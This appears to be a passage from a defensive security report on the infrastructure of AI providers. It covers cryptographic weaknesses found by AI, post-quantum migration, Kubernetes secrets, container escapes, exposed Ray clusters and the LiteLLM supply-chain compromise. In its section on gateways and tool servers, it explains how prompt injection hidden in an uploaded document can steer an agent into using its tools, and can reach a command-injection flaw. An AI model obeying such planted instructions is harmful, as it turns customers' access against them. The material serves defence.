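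Some early coverage confused these findings with Anthropic's research from two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) presented the NSA's advisory as following from that work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said the two are unrelated, and outside cryptographers judged that the lattice results do not threaten cryptography in use.

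### The case that 256-bit curves are weaker

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic library for the Go programming language, tried to work out the answer from the NSA's instructions. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed:

1. The NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and for the signature family that includes Ed25519. That covers both P-256 and Curve25519.
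2. It doesn't tell them to look for RSA, and it accepts 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it.
3. The discoveries came from AI companies, and the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary ones.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds it odd that the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA but flags P-256, which NIST rates as equal to the stronger 3,072-bit RSA. A possible innocent explanation, Garrett adds, is that some old software can handle only 2,048-bit RSA.

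Ryan Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, was less convinced. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he notes that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits. The same list could therefore have appeared without a new attack.

That objection lost some force the next day. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that its browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Garrett observes that Chrome will still trust authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys. Martin's *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (2026) reports that Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that would take too much computation to carry out.

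The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the newspaper for the broader claim that RSA is unaffected. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are at risk. His advice is sensible for planning, but it doesn't establish that RSA has weakened.

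On this evidence, 256-bit curves have probably lost some of their strength. An AI provider still can't tell whether an attack would cost thousands of dollars or billions, and the price greatly affects who might use one against its customers.

### What AI had already done to HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found mathematical weaknesses in two other algorithms. One was HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum signature standard. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that two years of expert review had missed. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing charges. The resulting attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the small version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, and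 nobody had deployed the scheme. The attack doesn't carry over to the adopted standards.

The same model improved an attack on a reduced version of AES-128 that has only 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on that version. An attacker would first have to get 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the victim's key, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages a second. Anthropic says Mythos found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

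The results fit a general difference between public-key and symmetric cryptography. A public-key algorithm needs a regular mathematical structure so that the private key can undo what the public key did, and that structure may contain another way to undo it without the private key. AES, a symmetric algorithm, doesn't need this kind of structure, so its designers could make it as irregular as they liked.

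### The mathematics behind each link

A break in elliptic curves would therefore affect some parts of an AI service and leave others alone:

| Link | Common algorithms | What an attacker gains by breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange for a connection | X25519 or P-256, increasingly combined with ML-KEM | The prompts, files and passwords sent over it |
| Website certificates | RSA, P-256 or P-384 signatures | The ability to impersonate the site |
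| Workload identity tokens | RSA or P-256 signatures | The permissions of any program the issuer vouches for |
| Software signatures | RSA, P-256 or Ed25519 | A malicious update that passes the signature check |
| DEK wrapping, usual on AWS and Google Cloud | AES-256 | The DEKs, but no practical attack is known |
| DEK wrapping, OpenAI and Anthropic customers on Azure | RSA | The DEKs, from their stored encrypted copies |
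| Stored prompts and files | AES-256 | The contents, but no practical attack is known |

Someone who breaks a signature algorithm can work out the signing key from the public key, without stealing it from its hardware security module. They could then forge a workload token, which would have much the same effect as the stolen signing key in the Storm-0558 intrusion, even if the AES keys were sound.

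A site's certificate depends on the keys of the authorities that vouch for it, as well as the site's own key. An attacker who works out an authority's private key can issue a certificate for any site the browser lets that authority vouch for. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that about one in four unexpired web certificates has an authority with a P-256 key above it. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before Chrome's March deadline, and most sites will get a replacement at an ordinary renewal. Chrome's rule doesn't cover private authorities, which many companies use for connections between their own servers, so a provider has to replace those itself.

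### DEKs wrapped with AES and with RSA

AES uses the same secret key, called a key encryption key (KEK), to encrypt and decrypt a data encryption key (DEK). An attacker who copies the stored files and their encrypted DEKs has no mathematical relationship to exploit and would have to guess a 256-bit key.

On Azure, OpenAI tells customers to choose an RSA key, and Anthropic's Azure setup also uses one. OpenAI's Oracle setup, by contrast, uses AES-256. An RSA KEK has a public part, the pair (N, e), and a private part, d. If P is the DEK with some padding added, the encrypted copy is

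W = P^e mod N,

and the KMS recovers it by computing P = W^d mod N. Anyone who factors N into p and q can calculate d and do the same. The usual estimate of the work needed to factor a large N by the best published method is

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

Researchers factored an 829-bit number in 2020. By this formula, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take more than 200 billion times as much work. Better engineering alone won't make 2,048-bit keys breakable any time soon, but a better factoring method might.

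An attacker who copied a customer's files from the AI company, along with their W values and the public key, could recover every DEK wrapped under that key version by factoring N once. The attacker could do this on their own computers without calling the KMS, so the customer's log would not record it and withdrawing the AI company's permission would not stop it.

Even destroying an RSA key-encryption key (KEK) wouldn't protect the data from an attacker who could factor its modulus, N, because the attacker could rebuild the private key from the public part. A customer that leaves an AI company and deletes its RSA key is therefore relying on nobody factoring N while copies of the data survive. An attacker couldn't rebuild a deleted AES key this way, because it has no public part.

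A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to factor the RSA modulus N efficiently. The best known general quantum attack on AES-256 would still take around 2^128 steps. According to Stern (2026), AES-256 remains on the list of quantum-resistant algorithms approved for US national security systems. RSA with 2,048-bit keys appears secure for now, so an Azure customer has time to plan. But a customer whose records must stay secret for decades has a reason to prefer an AES key on another cloud.

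AES wrapping does not protect a DEK when the KMS returns it to an application, because the KMS sends it in plaintext inside a TLS connection. If that connection used X25519 alone, someone who recorded it and later broke the key exchange could recover the DEK and decrypt any copy they had of the encrypted file. Connections between an AI company and a KMS in a different cloud deserve the most attention because they may cross the public internet.

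### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

Suppose a customer uploads a contract in December 2026 over a connection protected only by X25519, and an eavesdropper records the encrypted traffic. If an attack on X25519 becomes practical in 2031, the eavesdropper can calculate the connection's key and read the contract, even if the provider changed algorithms in 2027.

The old key exchange therefore has to resist attack until the last data sent under it no longer needs to be secret. If the provider finishes moving its connections in June 2027, and a contract sent the day before must stay confidential for seven years, X25519 has to resist attack until June 2034. Each month of delay adds another month of traffic that an attacker could read if X25519 is broken.

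Signatures are different. A browser checks a server's signature while it connects, and an attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2031 can't go back and impersonate the server in 2026. The old signature algorithm has to hold only until every client has stopped accepting it. (Signatures that serve as long-term evidence are an exception, since a forger could produce a contract in 2031 with a false date of 2026.)

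The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Hurst points out that adding a new root certificate doesn't protect a client that still trusts the old one, because an attacker can forge certificates under the old root and the client will accept them. The same applies to a server that accepts both old and new token signatures.

Because of this difference, most migration plans changed key exchange and left signatures for later. If a practical attack on 256-bit curves already exists, signatures need replacing now as well. Because the weaknesses have always existed, another government or laboratory may have found them earlier. Wang suspects that the NSA knew of one by 2015, but offers no direct evidence.

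### ML-KEM, ML-DSA and hybrid key exchange

The two main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which sets up a shared key, and ML-DSA, which signs. Both rely on lattice problems. In simplified form, the public key in ML-KEM consists of a table of numbers A and a list b, where

b = As + e (mod 3329),

s is the secret, and e is a list of small random errors. Without e, anyone could find s by ordinary algebra. With it, every known method becomes impractically slow at the standard sizes. Two computers use ML-KEM like this:

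1. The client creates a key pair and sends the public key.
2. The server uses the public key to produce a random shared secret and a ciphertext containing it, and sends back the ciphertext.
3. The client recovers the shared secret with its private key.

Hybrid key exchange runs an old and a new method together. The most widely available version, X25519MLKEM768, derives the connection's key from both an X25519 secret and an ML-KEM secret, so an attacker has to recover both. It adds about a kilobyte of data in each direction. According to Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argued for this kind of double encryption in 2025, citing the many post-quantum proposals that researchers have broken. The NSA had preferred ML-KEM alone, but its December advisory permits hybrids.

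If Valsorda is right about Curve25519, the X25519 half of the hybrid now gives less protection against a flaw in ML-KEM than its designers intended. The hybrid is still far better than X25519 alone, and both Valsorda and Google recommend it.

Replacing signatures is slower, partly because the new ones are larger. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, and a web connection normally carries several signatures. Browser makers plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates instead of just swapping the algorithm. An authority signs a batch of certificates once, and each site uses a short series of hashes to prove that its certificate is in the batch. Google expects authorities to offer these certificates early in 2027.

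### What a provider can change by itself

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. An agile application records which algorithm and key version produced each ciphertext, so it can still read old files while encrypting new ones with a different algorithm. It also needs a way to disable the old algorithm, which an attacker could otherwise keep using.

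Hardware often prevents a move to a stronger algorithm. According to Garrett, most security chips that hold computers' device keys support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256 if they are more than a couple of years old. RSA signing is much slower on these chips. Moving the key to software would allow a stronger algorithm but make the key easier to steal. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so keeping a P-256 key in hardware may still be safer if breaking P-256 costs more than that.

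A provider can move connections between its own servers to hybrid key exchange as soon as its libraries support it. OpenSSL has included ML-KEM and ML-DSA since version 3.5. The provider can also replace its private certificate authority, using ML-DSA if its software supports it and P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA otherwise. A list of where it uses each algorithm makes both changes much easier.

For other changes it has to wait:

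| Change | Who has to act first |
|---|---|
| Hybrid key exchange with customers' browsers | The network company in front of the service, if there is one |
| Hybrid key exchange with a model company or KMS | That company |
| Post-quantum website certificates | Certificate authorities and browser makers |
| Post-quantum signatures on workload tokens | The cloud platform that issues them |
| Post-quantum signatures on downloaded packages | Package registries and the makers of installation tools |
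| AES wrapping for customer-held keys on Azure | OpenAI or Anthropic |

If either end of a connection lacks ML-KEM, the two computers will usually fall back to X25519 or P-256 without an error. A provider that has upgraded its own side should therefore check which method its connections use.

At the end of 2025, the main clouds' key services were at different stages of post-quantum support. AWS KMS accepted hybrid connections and could create ML-DSA signing keys. Google Cloud KMS offered ML-DSA and ML-KEM keys in preview, while Azure Key Vault still offered RSA and elliptic-curve keys, with AES in its managed-HSM version. A provider that wraps its DEKs with AES can keep its current kind of master key, but it needs the hybrid connection because plaintext DEKs travel over it.

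Providers with US government customers have another constraint. OpenSSL's validated module, version 3.1.2, predates ML-KEM, so those providers can't yet use ML-KEM from a validated OpenSSL module. Yet from 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Otto. For civilian agencies, Matishak and Martin report deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures in the most important systems, and 2035 for the rest. (Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition.)

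Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Valsorda wants the transition to come before all other cryptographic work but concedes that flaws letting an attacker run code may matter more. An AI provider with an unpatched document parser should patch it first. It should then move its outside connections to hybrid key exchange, because traffic recorded before the move can't be protected afterwards.

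## How do orchestration tools come to hold keys and plaintext?

Kubernetes might start an AI provider's document service on any of a hundred machines and move it to another an hour later. Wherever it runs, the service needs a database password, a key for the model company's API, and an identity that the key management service (KMS) will accept. Anyone who copied the container image, the packaged file that each machine downloads, would get any credentials inside it, so Kubernetes stores them separately and delivers them to whichever machine runs the service. An attacker who takes over Kubernetes can collect the credentials of every service it runs.

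### Where Kubernetes keeps passwords

Kubernetes stores credentials in objects called Secrets. According to Kubernetes' *Secrets*, each can hold up to 1 MiB, which is enough for a password, a token or a private key. Kubernetes runs containers in groups of one or more, called Pods. A Pod can receive a Secret as a file or as an environment variable, which is a named value that a program can read.

Kubernetes stores Secrets in etcd, the cluster's database. People and programs reach them through the API server, which handles requests to read or change anything in the cluster. By default, the API server writes Secrets to etcd unencrypted. They look scrambled on an administrator's screen only because Kubernetes displays them in base64, which anyone can decode without a key.

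Administrators can turn on encryption and keep the key either in a file or in KMS. Kubernetes' *Encrypting Confidential Data at Rest* explains what each choice protects against:

| Where the key is | Attacker who copies etcd | Attacker who controls the API server's machine |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption (the default) | Can read every Secret | Can read every Secret |
| In a file on the API server's machine | Can't read the Secrets | Can take the key from the file and read every Secret |
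| In a KMS, reached through a plugin | Can't read the Secrets | Can't copy the master key, but can use the keys in the API server's memory |

The plugin uses envelope encryption. In the current version, the API server derives a new data encryption key (DEK) for each write from a secret seed, so it seldom has to call the KMS. Kubernetes' *Using a KMS provider for data encryption* notes that the API server keeps decrypted DEKs in memory and can use them indefinitely without another call. This helps during a KMS outage, but if a provider withdraws access to the master key during a break-in, a running API server can still read the Secrets whose DEKs it has already decrypted. To stop this, the provider would also have to restart the API server, which may then make thousands of decryption requests and can't read the Secrets if the KMS is down.

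Some cloud companies now turn this encryption on by default. Amazon's Kubernetes service uses a KMS to encrypt all API data in clusters running version 1.28 or later, according to AWS's *Default envelope encryption for all Kubernetes API Data*. This doesn't cover the disks of the machines that run the containers. CoreWeave's *etcd Secrets Encryption at Rest* describes a similar default for clusters created after 24 June 2025. Customers with older clusters must rewrite their Secrets once, because turning on encryption doesn't encrypt Secrets already in the database. A provider that runs its own Kubernetes has to set up and maintain the plugin itself.

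Encrypting etcd makes no difference to a caller with permission to read a Secret, because the API server decrypts the Secret before returning it.

### How a container gets its identity

A program also needs a way to prove what it is, both to Kubernetes and to outside services such as KMS. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* describes how it gets one:

1. The provider assigns the Pod a service account, which is an identity for programs. If the provider doesn't choose one, Kubernetes uses the default account of the Pod's namespace (a named division of the cluster).
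2. The kubelet, an agent that runs on each machine, requests a signed token for the Pod.
3. The kubelet puts the token in a file that the container can read.
4. The program presents the token to another service, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the "audience", meaning the service the token is for.
5. The kubelet requests a replacement once the token has used up 80% of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old.

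A cluster can publish the public keys for checking these signatures. A cloud's identity system can then accept a Kubernetes token and give the program permission to call the KMS.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. Kubernetes sets a default lifetime of one hour and a minimum of ten minutes for tokens requested this way. But the program has to reload the file each time the token changes, and a program that reads it only at start-up will eventually fail. To prevent such failures, OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, extends the lifetime to one year, and Red Hat's *Using bound service account tokens* says customers can't change this. The sample token in Kubernetes' documentation also expires 365 days after it was issued. A provider can find out whether its tokens really last an hour by checking the expiry time in one.

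When the Pod is deleted, the API server stops accepting its token about a minute after the Pod's shutdown period ends, even if the token hasn't expired. But an outside service that checks only the signature and expiry time would keep accepting the token until it expires.

Kubernetes puts a token for its own API into every Pod by default, although a service that reads contracts probably never calls that API. Turning this off is one of the easiest protections to add. It takes one line of configuration, and the provider can leave it on for the few programs that need the token.

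### What a broad role permits

Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what each user and service account may do in the cluster. Some permissions allow more than their names suggest, as Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns:

| Permission | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|
| List Secrets | Read the contents of all the Secrets, as well as their names |
| Create Pods in a namespace | Read every Secret in the namespace and act as any of its service accounts |
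| Create service-account tokens | Obtain a working token for an existing account |
| "Get" access to a machine's kubelet through the API server | Run commands in every Pod on that machine, without appearing in the audit log |
| A wildcard covering all resources | Use every type of object in the cluster, including types added later |

Permission to create Pods is the hardest of these to withhold. A build pipeline that deploys the document service must create Pods, directly or indirectly, so it can also read every password in the same namespace. The Kubernetes project considers boundaries inside a namespace weak and recommends separate namespaces for programs or customers that need different levels of trust.

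A provider could go further and give each customer a separate namespace, service account and copy of every service. The KMS could then allow each copy to decrypt only its own customer's files, so an attacker who hijacked one copy couldn't use it to decrypt anyone else's. But a provider with 200 customers and 15 services would have to run 3,000 deployments instead of 15, and most of them would use memory while idle. The provider could spend less by giving each service its own service account and running separate copies only for customers who pay for them.

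### Containers that share a kernel

These roles matter only while containers stay isolated. Containers on one machine normally share a kernel, so a container runtime, most often runc, sets up the restrictions that separate them. An attacker who escapes from a container and gains full control of the machine can read the tokens, Secrets and plaintext of every other container on it, and can also use the kubelet's credentials.

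In November 2025, the runc project fixed three flaws that allowed such escapes. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, traces them to runc's assumption, while setting up a container, that certain file paths still led to the expected files. A malicious container could redirect those paths. Two of the flaws could make runc give the container write access to files that control the host's kernel. The third could redirect runc's writes and disable the security labels that would otherwise have blocked some attacks using the other two. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) also notes that an attacker could break out of the container or crash the host.

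Two of the three flaws affected every known version of runc. To exploit any of them, an attacker had to influence how a container started, for example by supplying its image or the instructions for building it. The risk was therefore small for a provider that runs only its own carefully checked images, and much greater for one that builds and runs code for its customers, as some coding agents do. All three flaws scored 7.3 out of 10 for severity, but Sarai warned that the score was for runc alone and would probably be much higher for a networked system such as Kubernetes.

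The fixes came in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. They required more than 20 patches, and an early version sent to vendors stopped some containers from starting on busy machines. In a deliberately harsh test on a laptop, Sarai saw this happen about 3% of the time. The public release corrected the problem.

User namespaces, a Linux feature, let a program act as the administrator inside its container while having only an ordinary user's rights on the host. They would have blocked the two flaws that gave containers write access. For the third flaw, Sarai suggested running runc with reduced privileges. The maintainers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from them as security flaws. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had flaws similar to runc's, so switching to either would not have been a dependable defence.

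### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

Containers that run models usually need access to a graphics processor (GPU). The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to NVIDIA GPUs and their drivers. Part of the toolkit runs outside the container with full control of the machine, so isolation depends on it as much as on runc.

CVE-2025-23266, which scored 9.0 for severity, was a flaw in that privileged part. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a failure to restrict environment variables before starting a setup program. Whoever made the container image could set those variables and so influence a program running with the host's privileges. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, explains in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious image could take over the machine this way.

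The danger was greatest on clouds where several customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, because one customer could have read or altered the others' data and models. Techzine's *Critical vulnerability NVIDIAScape threatens AI ecosystem* reports that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, but that figure doesn't show how many of them let strangers supply container images. Keeping a machine off the public internet didn't protect it, since the attack arrived inside an image.

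Wiz reported the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. According to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*, NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes. Wiz lists Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but its instructions for older versions imply that 25.3.1 contains the fix. Providers that couldn't update immediately could turn off the faulty setup step.

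Wiz had disclosed a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier and argues that a provider should never rely on containers alone to separate customers. Wiz sells cloud security products, but the runc flaws four months later support its argument. A sandboxed runtime gives each container its own kernel, either in a small virtual machine or as a program that replaces the real one, so an attacker who escapes the container still has to escape the sandbox. Sandboxes use more memory and slow some programs down, and connecting them to GPUs takes extra work.

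Dedicated nodes (machines reserved for one customer or one kind of work) limit the damage if an attacker escapes, but they can be expensive for GPU work. Three customers who each need two GPUs can share one eight-GPU machine, while giving each customer a separate eight-GPU machine means renting 24 GPUs and leaving 18 idle. Kubernetes recommends at least keeping Pods with powerful credentials away from untrusted or public-facing ones, which costs much less because several customers can still share a machine.

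### Ray on open networks

Ray is a cluster orchestrator that spreads Python programs, such as model training or inference, across many machines. Its developers designed it for private networks. Ray's security guidance states, "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." The people who deploy Ray are responsible for providing the trusted code and safe network it relies on.

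Many deployments don't meet those conditions. Without added protection, anyone who can reach a Ray cluster's job interface can run code on it. This is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but the listing is disputed because Ray is designed to run submitted code. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report from the security company Oligo, says attackers were using the flaw to take over Ray clusters and build a self-spreading botnet (a network of hijacked machines). Oligo had seen attacks on the same flaw in March 2024. According to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in late 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the earlier attacks.

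An exposed server may not have been attacked, and many probably hold no customer data. But a cluster that serves a model to customers has their prompts in memory and often has storage credentials too. Ray's maintainers are right that a password wouldn't make it safe to run strangers' code, but the number of exposed servers suggests that written warnings haven't been enough to keep Ray on private networks.

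Ray 2.52.0 introduced optional token authentication, which requires callers to present a token when it is enabled. Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed the default as "disabled" in May 2026. Anyscale, the company founded by Ray's creators, says in *ray security token based authentication* that token authentication will become the default for all clusters in a later release.

Even when the token is turned on, one token covers the whole cluster, so anyone who has it can submit any job. The Ray project also warns that the token travels in plaintext if the connection isn't encrypted. Customers who need isolation from each other should therefore have separate Ray clusters, which brings back the cost of idle machines.

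For Ray clusters on Kubernetes, Google Cloud recommends network rules that restrict who can reach the job interface. It also suggests withholding the Kubernetes token from Ray's Pods, because Ray jobs aren't expected to call the Kubernetes API. Neither measure needs extra machines, but someone has to update the network rules as the provider adds services.

### Gateways, agent frameworks and tool servers

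An LLM gateway handles both prompts and keys because it has to translate each request and send it with the model company's real key. If the gateway connects to four model companies, an attacker who takes it over gets the keys to four accounts and every prompt that passes through.

Cesarano and Monperrus report that a backdoored release of LiteLLM stole cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets and server login keys. These could give attackers access to systems unrelated to routing prompts.

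Agent frameworks hold plaintext, including the documents and tool results they add to each prompt. Tool servers carry out the model's requests, such as searching a mailbox or updating a database. They need credentials for those systems, often access tokens that belong to the customer.

An attacker can also exploit a tool server's credentials without stealing them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an uploaded contract, and the model follows them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text could be harmless to an isolated chatbot but dangerous to an agent that can write to a database. The survey also advises developers to assume that users can extract an application's hidden instructions, so those instructions should never contain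 a key.

The provider's own staff are another risk, because operators with access to logs can read any prompts that the gateway or framework has copied there. Turning off prompt logging avoids making that copy, but makes it harder to find out why a customer got a bad answer.

A provider can reduce the exposure by keeping the keys out of the program that does the complicated work. Kubernetes' documentation on Secrets gives the example of splitting a web application into two containers. One handles users' requests and can't see the signing key, while the other holds the key and only answers simple requests for signatures. A provider could similarly run its agent framework in one container and use a small, separate program to add the model company's key to outgoing requests. An attacker who took over the framework could still read prompts and send requests through that program, but couldn't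 copy the key and use it elsewhere. The provider would have one more program to maintain, and each request would take slightly longer.

Tool credentials can also be narrower. If a customer asks an agent to summarise one folder, the tool server needs read access to that folder for a few minutes, not permanent access to the whole account. With narrower credentials, the agent has to request permission more often, and customers may start approving requests without reading them.

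### Flaws in published LLM software

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) examined what kinds of flaws occur in this software. It searched GitHub's security advisory database for terms such as "openai", "langchain" and "mcp" (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tool servers) and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026, covering 133 packages. Based on the packages' documentation, it classified 84 as existing mainly to run or coordinate language models, 16 as often supporting such systems, and 33 as having little to do with them.

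Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models. The most common flaw, with 24 cases, was code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's input as code. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) had 22 cases each. About 65% of the advisories were rated High or Critical in severity, and about one in five had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

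They then drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the two groups of packages connected with language models. Two people independently sorted these into the ten LLM risk categories published by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks. They agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their differences by discussion. An advisory could belong to more than one category:

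| Risk category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency (a model with too much power to act) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 17 |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | 12 |
| Poisoned data or models | 7 |
| Weaknesses in embeddings | 1 |

The supply-chain category includes risks from any vulnerable dependency, and nearly everything in the advisory database is a package that other software depends on, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers had tampered with 44 packages. The sample covers only flaws that someone found and reported on GitHub, so it can't show how often attackers use them.

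Thirty-seven advisories fell into more than one category, and seven combined prompt injection, unsafe output handling and excessive agency. In one of those seven, an attacker's text influenced the input a model gave to a tool, and the software passed that input on to be run as a command without checking it properly. The coding mistake was ordinary command injection, but the attacker could exploit it by writing text for a model to read.

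An advisory's standard fields don't record whether a language model is part of the route to the flaw, which is why Shifat and colleagues had to sort the packages by hand. A provider deciding what to patch first lacks the same information. If an agent reads customers' files and calls an internal tool with a command-injection flaw, anyone who can get the agent to read a document may be able to reach the flaw, even though it may look unreachable because only the provider's own software calls the tool. Running each tool in its own sandbox, with only the credentials its current task needs, limits what such an attack can reach, but starting a new sandbox for every task slows the agent.

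## How did a compromised security scanner expose users of LiteLLM?

In March 2026, attackers published two versions of the LLM gateway LiteLLM that stole credentials from machines where they were installed. The attackers gained access through Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy's developers keep their code on GitHub, which hosts source code and runs build pipelines. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), an attacker exploited a misconfigured pipeline there in late February and stole a token with broad rights. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the replacement took a few days and the team didn't revoke all the old credentials at the same time. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly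 compromised* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, concludes that someone with a still-valid token could have copied the new credentials as the team created them.

On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, attackers used the remaining access. They published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, which stayed available for about three hours. Many pipelines run Trivy through a small GitHub package named trivy-action. They choose its version by a tag, a label that the owner can move from one saved state of the code (a "commit") to another. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious commits, along with all seven tags of a related package, setup-trivy. Even a pipeline that nobody had edited for a year would have picked up the malicious code on its next run.

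The malicious code ran before the normal scan, so users still saw the results they expected. The attackers had also copied the author names, dates and messages of the original commits.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how the compromise reached LiteLLM. Its pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which contained permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM, including a token for the Python registry PyPI. Trivy didn't need the token but could read it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that the pipeline installed Trivy through the system's package manager. If so, the theft probably happened on the evening of 19 March, when version 0.69.4 was available that way.

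The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the attackers as publishing through LiteLLM's pipeline, and the security company CloudSEK gave a similar account. But LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says early evidence pointed to a direct upload to PyPI that bypassed the pipeline. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts described stages of one attack. Its own evidence covered the theft of the credential, and LiteLLM's covered its use. The advisory from Python's packaging group gives the same sequence. This sequence is also more likely because FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found no matching release for either version in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. Reviewing changes to the source code would therefore not have revealed the attack.

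### What the code collected

Both versions searched for credentials usually stored on servers and developers' computers: cloud keys, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers, and Kubernetes tokens. They also read environment variables, where many applications keep their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. They encrypted what they found and sent it to the attackers.

If the code found a Kubernetes token, it tried to read Secrets across the cluster and to start a Pod with access to the files of every machine, according to SOCRadar. A provider that had left the default token in its Pods gave the code a token to use, though the token's role limited what the code could do with it.

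In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway, so a developer who used LiteLLM only as a library inside another program didn't trigger it. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so any Python program on a machine with that version installed could set off the theft, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

A mistake in version 1.82.8 revealed the attack. Each copy of the malicious process started Python again, which started another copy, until the machine ran out of memory. FutureSearch, an AI company, traced one such crash to LiteLLM and reported it. Its first notice, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), records that LiteLLM's owner account then closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. The attackers had probably taken over the owner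 account.

### Who was exposed and who was not

Python's installer, pip, normally fetches the newest version that a project's requirements allow. Anyone who installed "litellm" during the attack without naming a version would have received malicious code. A project that was pinned to 1.82.6, meaning its requirements named that exact version, kept installing it instead.

People who had never chosen LiteLLM could receive it through another package. FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency:

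| LiteLLM versions the package accepted | Packages | Could bring in a malicious version? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 283 | Yes |
| Any above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included the malicious versions | 383 | Yes |
| A range that excluded them | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

So 88% of these packages would have allowed the malicious versions to be installed. This figure is a poor guide to how many users were affected, because many of the packages may have had no new installations that morning. It also excludes packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package.

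Developers can use a lock file to protect an application even when its dependencies are this permissive. The file records the exact version and hash of every package, including transitive dependencies, and the installer uses those versions instead of looking for newer ones. But a library's lock file protects only the library's own developers. Someone who installs the library in another project gets whatever versions its published requirements allow.

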